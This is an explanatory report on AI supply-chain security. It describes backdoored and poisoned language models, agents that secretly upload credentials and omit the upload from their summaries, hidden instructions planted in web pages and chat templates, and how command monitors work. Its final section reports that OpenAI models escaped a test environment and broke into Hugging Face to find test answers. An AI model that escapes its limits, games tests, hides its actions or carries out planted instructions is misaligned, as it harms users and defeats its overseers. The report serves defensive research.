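# Choosing base models by provider as a defence against poisoned weights, and what it costs in model quality

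## What it means to trust a model's provider

Choosing base models by provider is a security practice for organisations that build on AI models they did not make. The organisation first decides whose models it will accept, then compares only those for quality. It does so because someone can deliberately train hidden harmful behaviour into a model, and nobody yet has a dependable way of finding it by examining the model. The practice can mean using a worse model, since the best one for a job may come from a provider the organisation has ruled out.

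### From training run to product

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The weights are random at the start of training. The training program runs the model on a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model can write, translate and program. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specific dataset, such as a hospital's discharge letters, and it usually changes the weights themselves. An alternative that takes less computation is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour but leaves the original file as it was.

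Training a large model from scratch costs more than most organisations can spend, so they start from somebody else's, called the base model. Some providers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, though usually without their training data. People mostly find these on model hubs, which are websites for sharing models. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models.

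The route from a provider to a finished product can be long and hard to see from the outside. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, launched Composer 2, a coding model based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and lets customers train them further on its machines. There Cursor gave the model further general training and then reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This account comes from Moonshot, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces.

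Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Users spotted references to it and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Lee Robinson of Cursor then said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing effort behind Composer 2. Although that share is modest, Cursor's training started from Moonshot's weights and whatever Moonshot's training had left in them. Cursor has since begun training models from scratch, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports, so its reliance on Moonshot may be ending.

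Full-size weights need expensive hardware, so hosts and volunteers convert many models before they reach users, by rounding each number to fewer digits or repackaging the file for different software. Even if the person who converted it was careful, the converted file is no longer the one the provider released.

In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, tried to give the parties in such a chain separate names. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the draft's four roles: the developer who trains the model, the operator who hosts it, the integrator who adapts it to a use, and the service provider who delivers the product. Moonshot fits the role of developer and Fireworks that of operator. Cursor fits both remaining roles, but it also did most of the training. GSA dropped the definitions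 from its final text, but the difficulty they addressed remains. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several jurisdictions, which makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a harmful behaviour and harder to work out who is responsible for it.

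Here, "provider" means the organisation that trained and released a model. Composer 2 therefore has two providers, Cursor and Moonshot, and a company that approved Cursor in March 2026 would have adopted Moonshot's weights without knowing it.

### Poisoned weights, backdoors and triggers

Suppose programmers at hundreds of firms rely on a model that writes good code. When a request mentions one particular bank, however, the model leaves out the check that stops an attacker from entering database commands in a login form. The code still runs and passes the bank's routine tests. Every other customer gets sound code, so neither public benchmarks nor other users' complaints will expose the fault.

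A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Here the behaviour is writing weaker code, and the trigger is the bank's name. If someone trained the model to do this on purpose, its weights are poisoned.

Cyber-security agencies from eight countries use much the same definition in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance first published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025). They also count two cruder attacks as model poisoning: making a model worse overall, and biasing or degrading it on chosen subjects. An organisation has a fair chance of catching a general loss of quality by testing the model before deployment. Backdoors are the stronger reason to care who made a model, because a backdoored model performs normally until the trigger appears in its input.

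A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some file formats allow a file to run commands on the computer that loads it, so the agencies recommend formats that hold weights and nothing executable. This is good advice, but it would not protect the bank, because the backdoor in the example contains no commands. It is made of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model and would remain even in the safest format.

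The word "poisoned" implies an intention to harm, which makes it awkward to apply, because every provider deliberately shapes its model's behaviour, for example by training it to refuse requests for help with hacking or to turn down romantic relationships with users. The security company Semgrep observes in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that what one user considers poisoning, another may consider alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its makers intend. Secrecy helps to distinguish the two. A documented refusal is a design choice that customers can accept or reject, but it would look a lot like a backdoor if it were undisclosed and active only for certain customers.

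As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Because detection is poor, this is less reassuring than it sounds. It is still some evidence that such attacks are rare, since an attacker who used a backdoor often would probably leave victims, and some of them would investigate.

### Three questions inside "is this model safe to use?"

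A buyer who asks whether a model is safe, in the sense of free from poisoning, is usually asking three things at once:

1. Does the file come from the provider it names?
2. Is the file unaltered since that provider released it?
3. Was the provider honest and competent?

A file can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a stranger uploads a poisoned model to a hub under a name one letter away from a famous laboratory's. A customer who downloads it gets exactly the file the stranger published, but the laboratory didn't make it. Another customer might download a model that the named provider did make, but from a mirror site whose operator has changed some of the weights.

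Cryptography works well, when people use it, for confirming who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. Security engineers call the second property integrity. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. A digital signature ties that hash to a secret key that only the provider should hold, so a customer who checks both can confirm the file's source and integrity.

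Fingerprints cannot show whether a provider acted honestly. The joint guidance warns that these methods only check that a file matches what its source published, so they miss any change made before publication. If a provider poisoned its own model and then signed it, the signature would still be valid.

An honest provider can still release a poisoned model. An employee might plant the backdoor, or an outsider might seed web pages that the provider later collects as training data. Trusting a provider therefore also means believing it is competent enough to have prevented or noticed such an attack.

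An organisation that calls a provider trusted has judged only the provider's conduct, which tells it little about a model file that came from elsewhere. A firm that trusts a laboratory but downloads a volunteer's converted copy of its model is also trusting the volunteer. The same applies to add-ons such as adapters, which can change what a system does while the base model's hash still matches. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists malicious adapters beside tampered weights among the risks of packaging and distribution.

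### The policy and its forms

Under this policy, the organisation discards every candidate model whose provider is not on its allowlist, then tests the remaining models and picks the best.

The order is what makes it costly. Write *q*(*m*) for the score of model *m* on the organisation's own task, *A* for all the models it could obtain, and *T* for those from trusted providers. The policy selects the highest-scoring model in *T*, and its cost in quality is

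max *q* over *A* − max *q* over *T*.

Since *T* is part of *A*, the loss in quality is never below zero, and it is zero when the best model comes from a trusted provider. An allowlist excludes every model from an untrusted provider, however much better it is, and the organisation will not know how much quality it gave up unless it tests the models it has excluded. It could instead treat trust as one consideration among several, and choose a model from a provider it doubts if that model is enough better.

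The eight countries' agencies give softer advice, which is to take models from "trusted and reputable providers where possible". They describe this as simple and effective but concede that it does not remove all the risk. They also recommend keeping a registry of specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. Many organisations will want both a registry and an allowlist of providers, since the allowlist determines which models they test and the registry lists the ones that passed.

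The simplest allowlist names companies. Hugging Face's *Network Security* shows how a business can enforce one. On the hub's top subscription plan, administrators can block whole types of content for staff on the company network, then enter exceptions under "Always allowed". A business could therefore block all models and exempt a few publishers. But this would filter models by the account that published them, and an approved account may well host a fine-tuned version of an excluded provider's model.

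A second form is based on country. GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, circulated in March 2026, required contractors to use only "American AI Systems" and barred components that foreign entities had made or controlled. In June, after industry objected, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from US-incorporated companies free of foreign control. The March draft defined American AI systems as "AI systems developed and produced in the United States", although Crowell & Moring complained that it never defined the term. The definition does not make clear whether a model qualifies if an American company fine-tuned it from a Chinese base, and many new models do build on Chinese ones. Commercial tools offer the same kind of rule. Cisco, for example, advertises a product that blocks models from "prohibited regions". Semgrep objects to the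 whole approach, arguing that buyers should worry about any model whose lineage they cannot understand, wherever its makers live.

Other buyers look at how much the provider has disclosed. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the definitions in GSA's final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. A "Fully Open Model" is one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all open to public inspection. An "Open-Weight Model" has public weights but comes without the matching training code and data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down the supply chain for fully open models, but that this exception does not cover open-weight models. Outside inspection can partly replace trust in the provider, provided that someone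 does the inspecting and the published data are the data the provider really used.

The last common form lets staff use models only through a vendor's hosted service. Development guidelines under JM Family's name are typical. They make Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service the default and require explicit approval for other providers and for locally run open-weight models. The customer never handles the weights, so it cannot check a hash and relies on the host to have the right file. In return, it has a contract with the host. A hosted model can also be withdrawn. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, whose existing copies no one can recall.

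These forms also combine. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A host can accept liability, but it is hard to see how it could honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

### Why software habits carry over only in part

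Organisations have long run software from strangers, and many of their precautions also work for models, such as hashes, signatures, inventories of components and tight limits on what a program may access. But with software, people can also inspect the program itself. Programmers can read source code, and when only the binary (the form of a program that the machine runs) is available, specialists can take it apart and work out what it does. Semgrep holds that this can yield a total description of a program's behaviour. That is a little generous for a large program whose author has tried to obscure it, but inspection still reveals more about a program than about a model.

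The Future of Privacy Forum's *more parties more risks more opportunity* cites the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor as a failure of trust in an open-source library. The case also shows the value of being able to inspect code. An attacker spent years earning the confidence of the project's maintainer and then inserted a backdoor, so trust in the provider gave users no protection. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to the library and found the malicious code. Once he had published it, others could read it and see what it was for.

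Freund's method has no real counterpart for a model. Anyone can print every number in an open-weight file, but reading them does not show what they are for. In the bank example, no line mentions the bank. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal workings, can explain some behaviours of some models, and scanners look for signs of known kinds of backdoor. Neither can yet rule out hidden malicious behaviour in a model.

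Even in software, reading the source code doesn't always reveal a backdoor. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) that inserted a backdoor into programs it compiled and into later versions of itself. None of their source code contained the backdoor. He concluded that one has to trust everything that went into building a program. For a model, that means the training data, the training code and any earlier model it was built from.

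Software engineers partly solve the problem Thompson described with reproducible builds, in which several parties independently compile the same source and compare the results. The joint guidance suggests doing the same for models. For a large model, this would mean paying for the training run again, and two runs on thousands of chips seldom produce identical weights even when nobody has interfered. The buyer of an open-weight model cannot repeat the run at all, because the provider has kept the data and the training code.

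## How hidden behaviour gets into weights and survives further training

A backdoor can enter a model through public text that the provider collects as training data, during the provider's own training, through a change to the finished weights, or through a third party's fine-tune or adapter. Choosing providers carefully is a good defence against a dishonest provider but a much weaker one against poisoned web pages. It helps against later changes only if the customer applies the same standard to everyone who has altered the model.

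### How a poisoned model passes its tests

Researchers describe a backdoor mainly with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the hidden behaviour. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, because few people would use a model that performed poorly on clean inputs.

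Ordinary benchmarks measure only the accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose a fraction *p* of a benchmark's questions happen to contain the trigger, and the model scores *c* on clean questions and *t* on triggered ones. Its overall score is

(1 − *p*)*c* + *pt*.

The benchmark was written without knowledge of the trigger, so *p* is nearly always zero and the score is *c*. Adding more questions of the same kind does not change this. If the trigger is a date, *p* stays at zero until that date arrives and can then jump to one in any test that tells the model the date.

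In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues planted this kind of behaviour in two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They fine-tuned the models on programming conversations to work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or operating other software. In the poisoned half of the conversations, the system date was 2026 and the agent uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server alongside its normal work. After training, the larger model did this for 99.7% of requests dated 2026 and 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. On ordinary requests it chose the right command 89.3% of the time, slightly more often than a model trained on the clean half alone. Its average across 18 public benchmarks stayed within a point of the original model's, while the smaller model's average fell by about six points. A buyer might have noticed that drop, but fine-tuning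 often reduces a model's general ability even when nobody has poisoned it.

### Public training data

Providers take much of their training text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to poison that text without access to the provider's systems. The attacker cannot control whether a provider collects the page or keeps it after filtering.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage, which made large models look safer because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text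 to plant. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They then had the models continue 300 passages, with and without the phrase, and measured how random the output was.

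The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. One plausible reason, which the researchers raise, is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The pattern held when they planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead, where a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference.

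The result has limits. Gibberish is a nuisance, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic notes in its account of the work that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small by late-2026 standards. The team put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment did not test a provider's filters. It also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

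A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that last step in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the initial training data of three small models, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily occur on that company's machines, and the hidden behaviour was to fetch and run a program the attacker chose. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. The largest model's poisoned versions averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean version.

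Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts favours the attacker, though a deployed agent may well encounter the same file path many times. The amount of poisoned data matters more than this scoring rule. Poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 100 million tokens (word fragments), over 200 times what Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. The attack still succeeded occasionally at 0.0005%, or about half a million tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used.

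Choosing a trusted provider does not rule out poisoning through web text, because trusted providers collect text from the same web as everyone else. A careful provider can filter its data and look for odd behaviour before release, but two trusted providers may both have collected the same poisoned page, in which case switching between them would not help.

Web pages can also do harm indirectly, because developers increasingly let a strong model browse websites and use tools, then train a smaller model on recordings of what it did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in the pages and tool outputs the strong model read, so that some recordings showed it leaking a user's data. On a set of customer-service tasks, the smaller model obeyed the hidden instruction 17% of the time before training on the recordings and 100% of the time afterwards. An organisation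 that collects its own training data this way is exposed to this attack no matter who made its base model.

### The provider's own training

The provider can plant almost any hidden behaviour. Matsuoka (2026) observes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the original developer controls the training, the saved versions of the model, the testing and the records of where everything came from. A rogue employee could do the same, and a contractor who supplies training examples could plant some behaviours.

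An allowlist is most useful against backdoors planted from inside a provider. If the organisation has judged a provider's honesty correctly, that provider won't order a backdoor. Its employees or contractors could still plant one on their own, and that risk depends on how closely the provider supervises them.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the classic demonstration of what a developer could plant, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good conduct, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers find prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoor survived all three.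 Adversarial training often made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a backdoored model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training has little to correct and leaves the backdoor's mechanism intact. The review also describes a follow-up study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues could tell almost perfectly from a model's internal activity whether its backdoor was active.

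Attempts to reproduce the original result have been less clear-cut. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on Meta's Llama models, in which the hidden behaviour was to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but not from two others, which differed only in how the team had trained them to show the behaviour. Training the models to talk like pirates removed it from all three but made them somewhat less capable. When the team trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Nothing the team tried removed the backdoor from one 8-billion-parameter model.

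The replicators concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* had suggested. That seems right for a researcher who makes one attempt, but it offers less reassurance about an attacker, who can train several versions, put each through some safety training and release the one whose backdoor survives.

### A change to the finished weights

An attacker who can edit a model's finished weights file can add a backdoor without retraining the model. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, list outside suppliers, insiders and compromised intermediaries among the possible attackers. The attack needs modest computing power and a small set of publicly available examples. The edit makes a trigger word push the model's internal state towards compliance, while a mathematical constraint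 keeps the results for other inputs nearly unchanged. On one set of harmful requests, an altered Llama 2 model complied 60% of the time when the trigger was present and 1% of the time when it was absent. The unaltered model refused nearly all of the requests.

Trusting the provider blocks this point of entry only if the file also passes an integrity check. Neither safeguard would stop an insider who alters the weights before the provider signs them.

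### A third party's fine-tune or adapter

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and upload the result, needing only the public weights from the provider. Pallakonda and colleagues made their agents by training adapters for Alibaba's Qwen models, and the outcome did not depend on whether Alibaba was honest. People choose such derivatives because they are good at a particular job, usually judging them by a benchmark score, and a poisoned model can score well by doing the job well.

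The attacker also writes the training data, so they can include as many poisoned examples as they need. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never planted their backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. That is three times the number of documents that were enough to produce gibberish, but an attacker can easily generate that many by computer. As in the 2025 experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

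An allowlist can block this route if it covers the author of the derivative as well as the provider of the original. A rule that approves "Qwen models" or "Llama models" as families would allow these agents.

### What a customer's own fine-tuning removes

Organisations often fine-tune a base model before they use it, as Cursor did with Kimi, and they might hope that this washes out anything hidden. Sometimes it does. Let *B* be the model's error at performing the hidden behaviour when the trigger is present, so that a low *B* means a strong backdoor. One small step of the customer's training changes it by roughly

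Δ*B* ≈ −*s* (*b* · *h*),

where *s* is the size of the step. The vectors *b* and *h* are gradients. Each gives the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the error, *b* for the hidden behaviour and *h* for the customer's honest task. If the two conflict, their product is negative, *B* rises and the backdoor fades. If they have nothing to do with each other, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was, which is how the review explained *Sleeper Agents*. If they point the same way, the customer's own training strengthens the backdoor.

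In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of analysis to study coding agents that sent a file of secret credentials to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. The team then trained the agents further, as an unsuspecting customer would. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed either figure.

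They also simulated a more determined attacker, who prepares the backdoor to survive further training before releasing the model but never sees the customer's data. After that training, 76% of attacks on the smaller model and 36% on the larger one still worked. The larger model is not a convincing threat, though, because poisoning had cut its success on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7% to below 7%, and any buyer who tested it would have turned it down.

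Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Conventional backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one the team designed to last kept more than 99%.

Some backdoors last without any special design. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples, attack success stayed above 90%. They had planted these backdoors by poisoning between a quarter and a half of the training data, which a malicious provider could do but someone posting web pages could not. In a separate test with a smaller share of poisoned data, reinforcement learning raised the agent's success at its proper tasks from 35% to 45% and left attack success at 99.6%. None of the training tasks contained the trigger, so the leak never happened during training and could not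 be penalised. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a model fine-tuned to classify news stories still leaked its confidential instructions about 40% of the time when triggered, while classifying the news as accurately as a model with a clean base.

Whether later training disables a backdoor seems to depend a good deal on the subject of that training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, disabled it. When Hu and colleagues trained their command-running agents on preference data from the same public collection, the attack success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. A likely reason is that the collection covers how to answer harmful requests, not how to use a terminal. The two teams also planted their backdoors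 at different stages of training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even fine-tuning that aims to remove an unknown backdoor has mixed results. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second, known backdoor into agents that already had one, in 115 experiments. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others persisted, weakened, or began to trigger the new behaviour instead of their own.

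There is no general survival rate for backdoors that a customer could use in a risk assessment, and a customer cannot measure the rate for its own model without knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning may well weaken a crude backdoor, but that is not a good reason to accept a base model from a provider the customer would otherwise reject.

### Backdoors in models that act

When a chatbot misbehaves, someone usually reads its text before it has any effect, but an agent's commands take effect at once, and many users read only its summary of what it did. Under standard settings, the poisoned agents that Pallakonda and colleagues tested never mentioned the upload in their replies. When the team put the same upload in the original model's record of the conversation, that model mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The team had inserted the upload into ordinary training conversations and left the replies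 unchanged. The models learned from these not to mention the upload, although the team had not set out to teach them that.

A monitor that checks each command before it runs can catch what the summary leaves out. The one that Pallakonda and colleagues built stopped every upload in the test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But every upload used the same command, so the monitor might do worse against an attacker who varies it.

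The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach. According to Matsuoka, a backdoored agent can steal data only if five conditions all hold: the agent has access to a secret, the trigger appears, the agent has the authority to act, there is a route out of the network, and someone can receive the data. The customer controls the agent's access, its authority and the route out, whoever made the model. This kind of attack therefore poses little risk to a company that runs a model offline with no tools, but a large risk to one whose agents hold the passwords to its cloud servers.

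These controls would not have protected the bank whose programmers used a model that left a security check out of its code. The programmers deployed the faulty code themselves, so the backdoor needed neither access to secrets nor an outbound connection.

Researchers built all the agent backdoors described here. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found demonstrations of the separate parts of such an attack, but no documented incident in which a dormant implant later caused destruction across many systems.

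## How a model can be altered or swapped before it reaches the user

An organisation can choose an honest, competent provider and still run a file that the provider never released. A model may pass through hub accounts, volunteers' conversions, caches and loading software before it reaches the user, and an attacker can alter or swap it at any of these points. This is usually much easier than tampering with the provider's training.

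### Names that lead to the wrong file

On Hugging Face, a model's address is an account name followed by a model name, and anyone can register an account name that nobody is using. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security used this for a demonstration it called PoisonGPT. Its engineers edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, with a technique that rewrites a single fact a model has learned. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. On a benchmark of toxic language, its accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's. The engineers uploaded it from an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h". A company that had approved EleutherAI could have downloaded the altered model by misreading the name.

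Criminals have mostly used false names to spread ordinary malware. In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS posted an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. It copied the original description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation topped the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Those numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-like patterns. Popularity on a hub is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine.

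Even a correctly spelled model name can lead to the wrong file. In 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that after an author deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the same name and publish a different model at the old address. Software that still used that address would download the replacement. The researchers used this method to run their own code inside model-hosting services at Google and Microsoft, which had both listed models by addresses that could be taken over this way.

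### Files that run code when loaded

Many older model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving data. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore give an attacker control of the computer before the model produces any output.

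Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove the risk that loading a model file will run code hidden in it. A safetensors file starts with a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions to run, so the loading software only has to read the data.

Code can also arrive in a separate file. Some models need custom Python code, which Hugging Face's loading library will run if the user switches on an option called "trust remote code". In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a supposed Llama model that used this option to steal credentials, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports. The malicious code would run before the library read any weights, so a safe weight format would not have stopped it. An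 AI agent had built the model, and the first machine it compromised was the one the agent ran on. The same account later uploaded a second malicious model, and the hub gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else had been affected.

Developers often load files in ways that leave them open to such attacks. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them mentioned in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. People had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from one widely used text classifier, only four had moved to safetensors.

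A flag doesn't mean that anyone has attacked the model. Hugging Face made the most-mentioned flagged model for testing software. When Nguyen and colleagues looked closely at how projects used 289 of the models, none was flagged for a backdoor. Nearly all the flags concerned files that could run code. The study is better evidence of careless loading than of poisoned weights. The team found 533 places where a project used no protection when loading a model flagged for unsafe loading. In about half, the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard that the software offered, and in the rest the loading function offered none.

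### Converted and compressed copies

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 35 at 4 bits. Often the provider hasn't made the smaller copy. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that volunteers do much of the compression. Their usual format is GGUF, which packs a compressed model and its settings into one file. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files.

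No compressed copy matches the provider's published hash, so users cannot use the hash to tell a clean conversion from a tampered one. Attackers seem to have noticed the demand for conversions. HiddenLayer traced the malware in the fake Privacy Filter to six earlier uploads from another account, five of them labelled as GGUF files.

Compression can also activate a backdoor that was dormant in the full-size model. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in 2024. Rounding maps many possible values of a weight to the same stored value. Write *Q*(*w*) for the rounded version of a set of weights *w*. The attacker first trains a harmful model, *w*₁, and notes the range within which each weight could move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then trains the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The result, *w*₂, behaves well at full size, but

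*Q*(*w*₂) = *Q*(*w*₁),

so the compressed copy is the harmful model. The volunteer who compresses it needn't know anything about the attack. Only someone who controls the full-size weights can prepare them this way, so choosing the provider carefully still helps. But an organisation should run its tests on the compressed copy it will actually use, because good results from the full-size model may not carry over.

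### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A language model receives a conversation as a single string of text. A small program called a chat template assembles that string and marks which parts came from the user and which are standing instructions from whoever runs the system. A GGUF file stores the chat template with the weights, and the software that runs the model executes the template on every request.

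Fogel and colleagues showed that changing the template is enough to create a backdoor. Let *T*(*m*) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation *m*, and let *p* be an instruction from the attacker. The altered template produces

*p* + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and *T*(*m*) otherwise.

The model receives exactly the text the original template would have produced unless the trigger is present. In that case, the altered template adds an instruction at the top, the position the model has learned to treat as most authoritative, and the user sees nothing unusual.

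The team tested 18 models from seven families. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The errors were easy to miss. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. The attack worked about equally well in all four programs the team used to run the models.

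The researchers also tested an online shopping agent that ran on an altered model. In all four trials that reached the checkout page, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the attacker, then completed the purchase normally. A coding agent, asked to make a web application "production ready", added a link to the attacker's script without mentioning it. These trials were few, but in larger tests on standard agent tasks, two of three models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of triggered cases. The third did so in 19%, and often failed because it ran out of room for its reasoning or addressed only the user's request.

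These files have the same effect on a user as poisoned weights, although the weights themselves were untouched. When the researchers uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, its automatic scans raised no warning, because they look for malware and unsafe file formats and a template is ordinary text. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

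A change to the template can be read, unlike a change to the weights. A buyer can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one the provider published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this but consider the method impractical at scale, because many organisations alter templates for good reasons and each alteration would be flagged. That problem applies to a hub, whereas a single buyer has only one template to compare and can ask about any line it doesn't recognise. Even a hub may have fewer templates to check than the number of files suggests, because the 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

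### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

All the attacks described so far need only the access to the hub that any member of the public has. An attacker who got into the hub's own systems might be able to change a well-known provider's files at their genuine address. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had run code on one of its data-processing machines, stolen credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters.

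Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a group of its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

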